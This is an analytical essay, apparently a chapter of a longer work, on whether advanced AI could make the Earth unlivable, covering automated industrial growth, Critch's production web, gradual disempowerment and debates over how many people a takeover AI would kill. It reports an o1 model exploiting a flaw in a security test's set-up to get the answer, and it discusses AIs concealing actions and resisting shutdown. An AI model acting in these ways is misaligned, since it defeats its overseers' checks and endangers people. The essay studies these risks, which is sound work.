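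### How fast could an automated economy grow?

A yearly doubling of energy use would be unprecedented. World energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year during the industrial era. China's electricity generation grew much faster after 2000, roughly tripling in ten years, but even at that pace a sixtyfold increase would take almost 40 years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that such an explosion is possible once AI can do all the work that people do. New factories are of limited use today because there are too few workers to run them. If factories could make their own workers, in the form of robots and computer chips, the economy could reinvest most of what it produced.

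He estimated the speed from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In notation that is not his, let x be the list of yearly outputs, A the inputs that industries use up for each unit of output, and B the machines and buildings they need for each unit. If the economy reinvests everything and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

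x = Ax + gBx.

Output either replaces what production has used up or adds to the stock of machines and buildings. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a single industry, and each dollar of its yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and equipment and requires a stock of machines worth 70 cents. If g is the continuous growth rate, then 1 = 0.5 + 0.7g, so g is about 0.71 a year and output doubles in just under a year.

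With the real tables, Binder found that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. He assumed no new technology, and thinks better production methods would probably speed up growth further.

Growth would be slower at first, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. In his model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If it then doubled every one to two years, energy use would reach 60 times the present level about 10 to 14 years after such AI arrives, instead of the six years in the simple calculation.

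Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, described an "industrial explosion" in 2025. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human labor, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They consider the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week. Bacteria and duckweed double in much less than a week, so physics does not forbid rapid copying, but unlike an industrial economy, they don't have to build power stations. Nobody has made the general-purpose atomic assembler that the final phase needs, so weekly doubling is far more speculative than yearly doubling.

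Robot production today is far from Binder's automated economy, which gives some reason for caution about his argument. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that output across all kinds of robot doubles about every three years on average. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though that number had been doubling every six months. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits production to about 500,000 a year, but Epoch AI expects this to change as suppliers respond to demand. These figures do not refute Binder, because they come from an industry that still depends on human workers.

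He also answers several objections. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so higher costs for minerals would hardly slow growth. Regulation could delay growth, but any country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them.

His answer about resources is less convincing for growth on the scale of these pathways. Input-output tables record what firms buy, so they leave out anything that is free, such as the planet's ability to shed heat or an unpolluted atmosphere. They also describe an economy in which land is still available at roughly present prices. The tables are reasonable evidence about the first few doublings but provide little evidence about the tenth, by which time industry would be running into the limits that matter for human survival.

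### Data centres today

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and AI accounted for only part of it. That total is less than 0.3 per cent of the world's energy use and about one two-millionth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. To release heat equal to 1 per cent of that sunlight, data centres would have to use about 22,000 times as much power as they do now.

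*AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (Nolan, 2025) describes a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. It will use 2.3 gigawatts, twice as much as New Orleans uses on its hottest days, and the local utility is building three gas-fired power stations for it. About half a million such sites would use as much power as 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

The carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuel to power computers matters more than the heat the computers give off. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2015 that carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuel traps more heat within about two months than the burning released. Waste heat is noticeable only where people use a lot of energy in a small area. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives average waste heat of 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe,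 about 10 and 17 times the world average.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on death by side effect

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with no interest in people would keep building power stations, factories and computers, and that people would die from the effects on the Earth. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

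One proposed example is waste heat from machines, which could eventually boil the oceans. This is physically possible, but people would die from the heat long before it happened. Heating and evaporating all the seawater takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Machines releasing as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would need roughly 1,000 years to supply that, even if none of the heat escaped to space. The human fragility argument depends much more on the few degrees of warming that would turn a tolerable climate into a deadly one than on whether the oceans boil.

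Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to act against people before side effects would kill them, because people might interfere with it or build a rival. Their case for death by side effect is strongest if the AI keeps expanding on Earth and does not value human life. The calculations above support their claim that unlimited expansion would be fatal, but cannot show that an AI would want to expand without limit.

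### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the method in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They did not estimate probabilities, and they asked only whether AI could kill everybody, not whether it would try.

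They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. They could not rule out disease, although the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles.

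The exception was a deliberate release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. According to Vermeer, a quantity weighing less than the plastic people make each year could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of this as "a true extinction threat", though the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute.

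In all three cases, the AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep operating without human maintenance. The researchers concluded that extinction was not plausible unless somebody intended it, and Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

This conclusion seems to contradict the human fragility argument, but it assumes that people could stop the AI. As The Sociable summarises the report, changing the climate on this scale could not be unintentional because the AI would have to hide its actions from people. It would have to hide them because people would otherwise stop it, but people could not stop a prepotent AI, so it could release the same gases openly, as an unwanted by-product. The study also did not examine waste heat, the loss of land or chemicals that nobody knew were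 harmful. Its finding is good evidence that AI is unlikely to end the species by accident while people can still notice and intervene.

The fourth obstacle also applies to accidents. Today's AI depends on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run. According to The Sociable, the researchers think this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. An industry that still needed human workers would therefore probably stop before its pollution killed everyone. That protection disappears once machines can maintain and replace themselves, which Binder's yearly doubling also requires.

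## Could many AI systems do this without any of them intending it?

Critch and Krueger also think that many AI systems could together make the Earth unsurvivable, even if each did roughly what its owner wanted. They compare the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs from competing firms reacted to one another and, without anyone planning it, wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, which would be impossible if the systems were prepotent as a group.

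They expect powerful AI to multiply quickly. Once somebody can make one powerful system obey one person, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will earn money by selling copies, and rivals will imitate it. To show the danger, they imagine that half of all people suddenly learn to think a thousand times faster. The result might be wonderful, but if the industries that sped up most were polluting ones, they could ruin the environment very quickly, even though nobody had become more malicious.

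Critch told the Future of Life Institute that AI is most likely to cause human extinction through externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He expected companies to make their products do what customers want, because that is profitable, and worried more about failures for which nobody is responsible. His example is an unexpected medical bill that the clinic, doctor, insurer or patient could have prevented, though preventing it was not clearly anyone's job.

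Suppose that 1,000 firms can each earn an extra $1 million a year by polluting, and that each firm's pollution does $100 million of damage, spread evenly across all 1,000 firms. A firm suffers only $100,000 of the damage it causes, so it gains by polluting. But if every firm pollutes, each earns $1 million and loses $100 million. These firms would all benefit from an enforced limit, like the one governments set for CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. Automated firms that the pollution did not harm would not have this reason to accept one.

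### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told a story about how this might happen:

1. Competing companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it outperform the rest. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers at the leading firms, who leave with generous payments.
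2. Automated firms in materials, construction, property, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another. Between them they make everything they need, so they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this group the production web.
3. The software has learned from business practice to produce as much as possible. People get plenty of cheap goods, so it is very hard to show a court that the firms have harmed consumers. Regulators cannot follow the trades.
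4. Even the firms' own directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everybody agrees that the firms are dangerous, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
5. The firms no longer have to please people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

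Critch wrote other versions that end the same way, in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks keep up by automating themselves and strict countries relax their rules to avoid falling behind. He calls such a course of events a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it does not matter who walks in front. In the story, competition keeps pushing firms towards full automation no matter who takes each step, so making one company's AI safe may not be enough.

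Critch wrote the versions to end the same way, so they illustrate his idea but do not test it. Some details are also doubtful. Ordinary industry would run short of land long before it noticeably reduced the oxygen in the air. In the fastest version, factories cover the planet, each building five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, whereas Binder expects a fully automated economy to double about once a year. The slower versions do not require growth nearly this fast.

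*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is responsible. It uses the production web as an example of "diffusion of responsibility", where nobody in particular is responsible. Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel and tobacco industries but have found them very hard to regulate. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up having to protect the trees. People could come to depend on automated industry in a similar way. These comparisons suggest that it is hard to close an industry people rely on, but they give less support to the idea that an industry could carry on without human customers, since oil and tobacco companies sell to people.

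In Critch and Russell's story, people might still shut down the production web, though doing so would cause decades of hardship and possibly famine. In that case, the web would not have been prepotent. Extinction in this story therefore depends on whether the firms become able to resist a shutdown before people agree to attempt one.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) explain why people might lose their influence over firms and governments at the same time. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and would fail if they neglected people for long. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay workers. For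 example, someone can buy a coffee because many people work to supply it and because she earns money by working.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to resist. Employers have other strong reasons to switch to AI, since they can copy an AI far faster than they can train a person, and labour laws and payroll taxes apply only to people. Workers who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it, which leaves employers even more dependent on AI. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, treats unemployment and extinction from AI as basically one issue.

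Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" from "absolute" disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment could cause extinction, and relative disempowerment does not automatically lead to it. If the economy grew tenfold while people kept spending what they spend now, their spending would fall from 70 to 7 per cent of the economy, but they could still buy as much as before unless prices rose. Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment could "plausibly" lead to extinction, but they give no probability.

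The evidence is indirect, because no economy has ever run without human labour. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, despite extensive automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that earlier machines replaced only narrow tasks, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. Oil states offer a partial comparison, because their governments depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Michael Ross (2001) found that such states tend to be less democratic, though other political scientists dispute that oil is the cause. Kuwait and Qatar still give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, but their rulers are people with relatives and compatriots to consider.

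Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technology. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of powerful AI could therefore cause major social conflict before the AI exists. These objections are a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but conflict would not necessarily make people safer.

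A reader commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises a more technical objection, that "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. People could then at least change course when they saw things going wrong. But that would protect everyone only if the people controlling the AI cared about everyone else's survival.

### What would have to fail?

Firms already pollute, but customers decide what they can sell, shareholders own the profits, and governments can fine them or close their factories. All of these limits would have to fail for a production web to kill everyone.

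People could lose their influence as customers if machines bought most of what other machines produced. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story of unintentional extinction in which robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Landowners then earn more by covering farmland with solar panels than by growing food, and most people starve. The machines also kill violent protesters, so some of the killing in the story is intentional.

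Before costs, solar power already earns far more per hectare than wheat. For example, a hectare of solar farm that averages 10 watts per square metre produces about 880 megawatt-hours a year, worth around $26,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. A hectare of good wheat yields perhaps 7 tonnes, worth about $1,500. Farmers still grow wheat because panels are expensive, demand for electricity is limited, and plenty of poorer land is available for solar farms.

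If machines had an unlimited demand for electricity, people would have to outbid them for the land. Seven tonnes of wheat can feed about 32 people for a year, so each person would have to pay a little over $800 to match what the panels earn. Most people could afford that today. The roughly 800 million who live on less than $3 a day would have to spend most or all of their income, and people with no income could not pay. The price would rise if machines were willing to pay more for electricity. Critch and Tsimerman's story therefore gives a reasonable account of how farmland could disappear, but it requires people to lose nearly all their savings, investments and public support as well as their jobs.

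The owners of automated firms would have to lose control too. A board of directors might tell its AI manager to stop asking for approval because the firm loses contracts while it waits. As with pollution, every board might wish that the others would slow down. But an AI that served its shareholders would warn them that farmland was disappearing, and shareholders facing hunger would care more about food than market share. So even with no single culprit, the damage would continue only if the AIs did not fully serve their owners or the owners could no longer change what the AIs did.

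Governments would have to fail almost everywhere, because a country that protected its farms could feed its own people whatever its neighbours did with theirs, at least until the climate changed. Long-lasting gases are an exception, since one large country with weak rules might emit enough to harm everyone. Critch expects strict countries to relax their rules to compete. The pressure is real, but economists who have looked for firms moving to countries with weaker pollution laws have generally found only a modest effect.

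If machines could run without human workers, people would lose wages and political influence, so the two checks would probably fail together. Neither check works while the harm goes unnoticed, as the harm from CFCs did before 1974, or once the industry can no longer be stopped.

### Would selection favour a planet for machines?

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, make an argument that does not depend on profit. They start with machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. Because repairs, copies and new designs are never exactly alike, some variants will affect their surroundings in ways that help machines like them last or multiply. Those variants will become more common, even if no machine intends this.

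Machines and people need different conditions. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, for example, and chip factories use gases that would poison people. Landry and Ellen conclude that selection would gradually make the Earth better suited to machines and deadly to people. They call this "substrate needs convergence" and argue that no control system could detect and correct every such change.

Microbes did something similar more than two billion years ago, when they began to fill the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other microbes of the time. But this took a very long time, and selection among machines could also be slow. If a variant multiplies 1 per cent faster than its rivals each generation, it takes about 1,400 generations to grow from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the population. That is about 1,400 years if a generation takes a year, and less than four years if it takes a day. Software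 can also check its copies for errors far more reliably than living cells can, so machines could suppress much of the variation that selection needs.

Even without that safeguard, selection would not usually favour a machine that used resources to change the atmosphere, because its rivals would benefit without using any of their own. A sealed case protects one machine from corrosion with far fewer resources than it would take to remove the oxygen from the whole planet. Selection could still spread a useful machine whose waste was deadly to people, just as oxygen was a waste product of the microbes. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect machines that do not protect the conditions people need to survive than machines that actively replace those conditions.

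### Crises that reinforce one another

Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society. It also has no single culprit. According to Jedlička's summary, her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological attacks, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such route, in which AI replaces so many workers that people cannot afford what they need to survive.

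Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out opposition. Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends with the irreversible collapse of society, which some people could survive.

There is better evidence that crises can reinforce one another. Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2015) used the term "synchronous failure" for crises that spread across several systems at once, and traced links between the 2008 financial crisis and sharp rises in oil and food prices. Michael Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and others (2024) defined a global "polycrisis" as crises in several world systems that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately.

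Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) modelled how such failures spread between two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. A single random network with an average of four links per point keeps a large connected part until about 75 per cent of its points have failed. When two such networks are joined so that every point also needs a partner in the other network, the whole system collapses suddenly once about 39 per cent of the points in one network fail.

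That model covers connections but not deaths. The computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972) does include population. In its standard run, population peaks and then falls during this century, but billions of people are still alive at the end. In a simpler model by Safa Motesharrei and colleagues (2014), the population can fall to zero, but everyone lives off a single stock of natural resources, and nobody can move elsewhere or change how fast they use it up. It models how one society collapses, so we can learn little from it about a species that lives in many different places.

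David Manheim (2020) proposed the "fragile world hypothesis", that technology may keep making society more complex and fragile until a catastrophic failure becomes almost inevitable. He presented it as a possible source of existential risk, but the mechanism leads most directly to the collapse of a technological society rather than to human extinction.

A fragile world might be safer in one respect, because a general collapse would also stop any automated factories that relied on the same power grids and supply chains as people. That might leave survivors with farmland and breathable air.

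### Critch's and Krueger's later views

In 2020 Critch and Krueger avoided arguing that extinction from AI was likely, but both have since said that it may be. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15 per cent. He gave a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities, and a further 50 per cent chance that they gradually hand over the Earth and die from pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. In most of the gradual cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. These are personal judgements, and he gave no calculation for them.

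He also changed his explanation of why people would let this happen. He expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to accept AI as humanity's successor, an attitude he called "successionism", and he expected these people to gain power as the economy stopped serving humans. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey, and AI researchers may not be typical. If he is right, obedient AI is not enough to prevent extinction, because some of the people it obeys will not mind if humanity dies out. Extinction would then be partly deliberate, unlike in the original production web.

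Critch proposes protecting industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. A reader commenting on another version of the essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, asks how this would work in practice. The reader also argues that technology advanced enough to automate the whole economy would probably kill everyone sooner in some other way, by accident or on purpose. If the reader is right, environmental decline is a less likely cause of extinction than Critch thinks, but the total danger is not necessarily smaller.

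Krueger (2026) wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that extinction could be more likely than not, and that it might come quickly, through an AI that escapes control, or slowly, through gradual disempowerment. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. Critch proposes a narrower ban, which would allow many uses of AI but strictly prohibit fully automated AI research.

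## Would powerful AI keep the Earth fit for people?

Most pathways to an unsurvivable Earth become much less likely if the AI that runs industry wants people to survive, even slightly. Writers on both sides of this dispute agree that if an AI had all the power and no reason to spare anyone, its industry would kill everybody. They disagree about how likely an AI is to be that indifferent, and about whether a slight wish for people to survive would be enough to protect them.

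### The cost of sparing people

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) lists reasons why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone. For example, the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect all its light. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings, objected that Soares had not quantified these reasons. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thought pollution from rapid industrialisation was a much more plausible danger than an enclosed Sun, but expected that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by roughly a month.

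Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

Christiano and Greenblatt consider the loss from a delay so small because they assume that the AI will go on to use the resources of space. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated that each year of waiting would lose about one part in five billion of those resources, since the expansion of the universe carries that share of the galaxies out of reach. At that rate, a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion, and even ten years would lose one part in 500 million.

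A powerful AI could also spare the Earth's sunlight and lose very little energy. Viewed from the Sun, the Earth covers a fraction (R/2d)² of the sky, where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. That is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so machines that surrounded the Sun but left a gap for the Earth would lose less than a billionth of the light. People need even less. As Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), eight billion bodies at 100 watts each run on 800 gigawatts. Crops turn less than 1 per cent of sunlight into food, so growing the food would take at least 80,000 gigawatts of sunlight, or about one two-thousandth of what reaches the Earth.

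Christiano concluded that even a very weak preference would decide the matter. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and he thought humanity would willingly spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or on respecting gods that hardly anybody believes in.

But the loss is tiny only for an AI that can wait without falling behind a rival. Suppose two automated economies compete and each doubles every year. If one pauses for a year to protect the Earth, it loses one five-billionth of the galaxies but ends up half the size of its rival. A month's pause would leave it about 6 per cent smaller, which could matter in a war. Christiano himself considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because a side that moves a few days faster may get a much larger share of everything. The firms in Critch's production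 web face the same problem, since each would lose business by holding back.

An impatient AI would also lose a lot by waiting. If it valued each year 10 per cent less than the year before, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by nearly 1 per cent. Greenblatt points out that such an AI has less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal with people.

### Is a low price a reason?

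Yudkowsky thinks the small amount of sunlight the Earth receives wouldn't give an AI a reason to spare it. He compares asking an AI for that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77, which is about the same share of his fortune as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily pay, but he has no reason to. His money would run out after about two billion gifts of that size, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

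Readers replied that Arnault does give to charity, about $100 million by one count, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the comparison only to refute people who believe that an AI would leave the Earth alone merely because the solar system is large, whatever the AI wanted. He is right, because how little an AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone matters only if it wants to do so at all. But Christiano's argument assumes that the AI has a slight wish to spare people, so the comparison does not answer it.

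Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to take all the sunlight they can get, because companies train their systems on ever harder problems, and he thinks this makes the systems more persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another mistake in the set-up, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. This shows persistence at a single task, which is very different from wanting all the sunlight.

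His other, better reason is that even if most AI systems were satisfied with very little, the few that were not would still expand, and a company whose AI was too easily satisfied would build another. Greenblatt agrees that a few expanding systems would be enough, unless the rest made a deal with them or fought them.

### Would AI care about people at all?

Christiano and Soares argued about this in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano estimated that humans, the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. He argued that it would be odd to be confident that AI will have a million times less concern than that, since AI systems learn by imitating people and their makers reward them for treating people well. He thought training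 would be unlikely to remove such a slight concern, because acting on it would take so few resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people became kind through unusual circumstances. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky lists about ten, such as early humans having to trade favours, living mostly among allies, and understanding others by imagining themselves in their place. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares adds that people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so people benefit from actually caring. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to turn out differently because it does not grow up in a tribe.

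Christiano replied that if ten separate causes each made people a little kinder, kindness can probably arise in many ways, and other minds will have causes of their own. He found one opposing argument more convincing. Evolution made people kind while they were still fairly stupid, whereas companies keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, which might remove its kindness. He thought this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

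Neither side has much evidence. Human beings are a single case, and present AI systems have never had the power to do without people. Christiano makes the more modest claim that nobody can be confident of complete indifference. Soares was unsure whether he would put his own confidence above 90 per cent.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is much more optimistic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis implies that intelligence alone does not guarantee that an AI would care about human values, but it is a claim about what is possible, so it does not show that an AI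 trained by people would be indifferent to them.

Likewise, foresight protects people from an AI's mistakes only if the AI wants to avoid them. An AI able to remake the Earth could presumably work out what its factories would do to the air, and could prevent much of the damage. But it might go ahead anyway, just as people have known for decades that carbon dioxide warms the planet and have kept emitting it.

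### Would slight concern keep living people alive?

Soares doubts that powerful AI would keep the Earth fit for people. He thinks there are many ways to care about weaker creatures, and few of them involve keeping the existing ones as they are. He wrote that he might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that also led them to discover friendship. An AI that cared slightly about something like human welfare might similarly replace people with creatures whose welfare it found easier or more worthwhile to improve.

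Christiano instead meant concern for what existing creatures want. An AI that killed people to replace them would plainly disregard what they want. A reader of Soares's earlier post suggested that AI might learn from human culture a rule against interfering with beings who already exist. An AI with this rule would leave people alone even if it had no interest in creating more of them. The rule would probably protect people better than a wish to increase happiness would, as long as it prohibited poisoning their air as well as attacking them.

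An AI might need fewer resources to spare people if it did not also preserve the Earth. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take less. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on a computer would take less still, perhaps a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people might choose the shelter or the copies. In the shelter, the species would survive on an otherwise uninhabitable Earth. Whether it would survive as computer copies depends on what counts as human, which Critch and Krueger deliberately leave open.

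### Could people be useful to AI?

An AI might also spare people because it still needed their work, and Greenblatt says that killing fewer people might help it keep human allies for a time. But an AI that depended on human work would not be prepotent, because people could stop it by refusing to work.

People might still hope to trade with an AI that no longer needed them. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of labour to make its own hot dogs and buns, and a less productive one needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

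The law assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. It does not imply that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the land. At the prices used earlier for wheat and electricity, the land that feeds one person would earn machines a little over $800 a year as a solar farm. If the machines could take the land, trade would protect people only if their work was worth more than that. An AI that could do the same work more cheaply would not pay people to do it.

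Soares compares people to horses after the invention of the car. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million by 1960. The animals could pull carts as well as ever, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Soares attributes the survival of horses to people who like having them around. The comparison therefore better supports the prediction that most people would die than the prediction that all would.

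Carl Shulman, who largely agreed with Christiano, suggested that people could also be valuable to an AI for science, or because other powerful beings might care how it treated them. The AI might meet an alien civilisation that would reward it for keeping humanity alive, or judge it by how it had treated its makers. Even a small chance of this could justify the few resources needed to keep people alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell humanity to aliens, but he expects it to sell stored brain scans, which do not need breathable air.

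Soares thinks an AI that feared people would build a rival would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever. Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that this would take few resources compared with feeding the person. If Shulman is right, an AI with even a weak reason to keep people alive would not have to fear them.

### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

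Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die if AI systems that disregard their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. In that case, he gives a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. He describes his analysis as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
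| AI that actively wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The first row comes closest to the human fragility argument. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because it expects someone else to reward it. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is competing with others, or never gets around to acting on it. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI has a motive and that it is enough. He then raises the chance of survival a little, because some AIs may care a good deal about people and others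 may not want to expand quickly.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed 85 per cent chance that an AI would care at least slightly about people. One reader accepted much of the reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, arguing that an AI would learn to care about real people only if its training had gone well, in which case it would probably not have seized power. If the chance were 12 per cent, the AI would have a strong enough motive to keep the Earth fit for people in only about 10 per cent of takeovers.

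Other estimates vary just as widely. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. In the same discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that it would kill everyone at one in three, but he later lowered this estimate. Levin gave a much higher figure in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a response to Greenblatt's notes. He expects about 89 per cent of people to die if there is a takeover. He thinks many such AIs would not weigh pros and cons so calmly, and that some would kill people even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests.

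Greenblatt's 15 per cent chance of extinction from industry and Critch and Krueger's claim that prepotent AI would be "likely" to make the Earth unsurvivable rest on different assumptions, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. Critch and Krueger assume that nobody has tried to make the AI safe, whereas Greenblatt has in mind AI whose developers tried and partly failed. That effort may be the reason the AI cares about people at all. The figures are also guesses, so we cannot use them to decide between the two claims.

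Little of this disagreement is about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI could destroy humanity. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and hardly ever about present facts. Christiano and Soares also disagree mainly about causes, in particular the kind of mind that training produces.

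They differ a little in what they care about. Soares cares mostly about how the whole universe turns out, so whether a few people survive in a corner of it matters less to him. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that warnings about AI should be accurate on that point. Soares also uses "kill" more broadly than some of his critics do. If an AI replaced humanity with an improved imitation, he would say it had killed everyone.

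### Could the limits last?

Even an AI whose goal was to keep the Earth habitable would have to go on succeeding. Critch and Krueger write that the limits on its effects on the environment would have to be "permanently enforced". The two theories they cite, on normal accidents and on highly reliable organisations, are based on very different cases.

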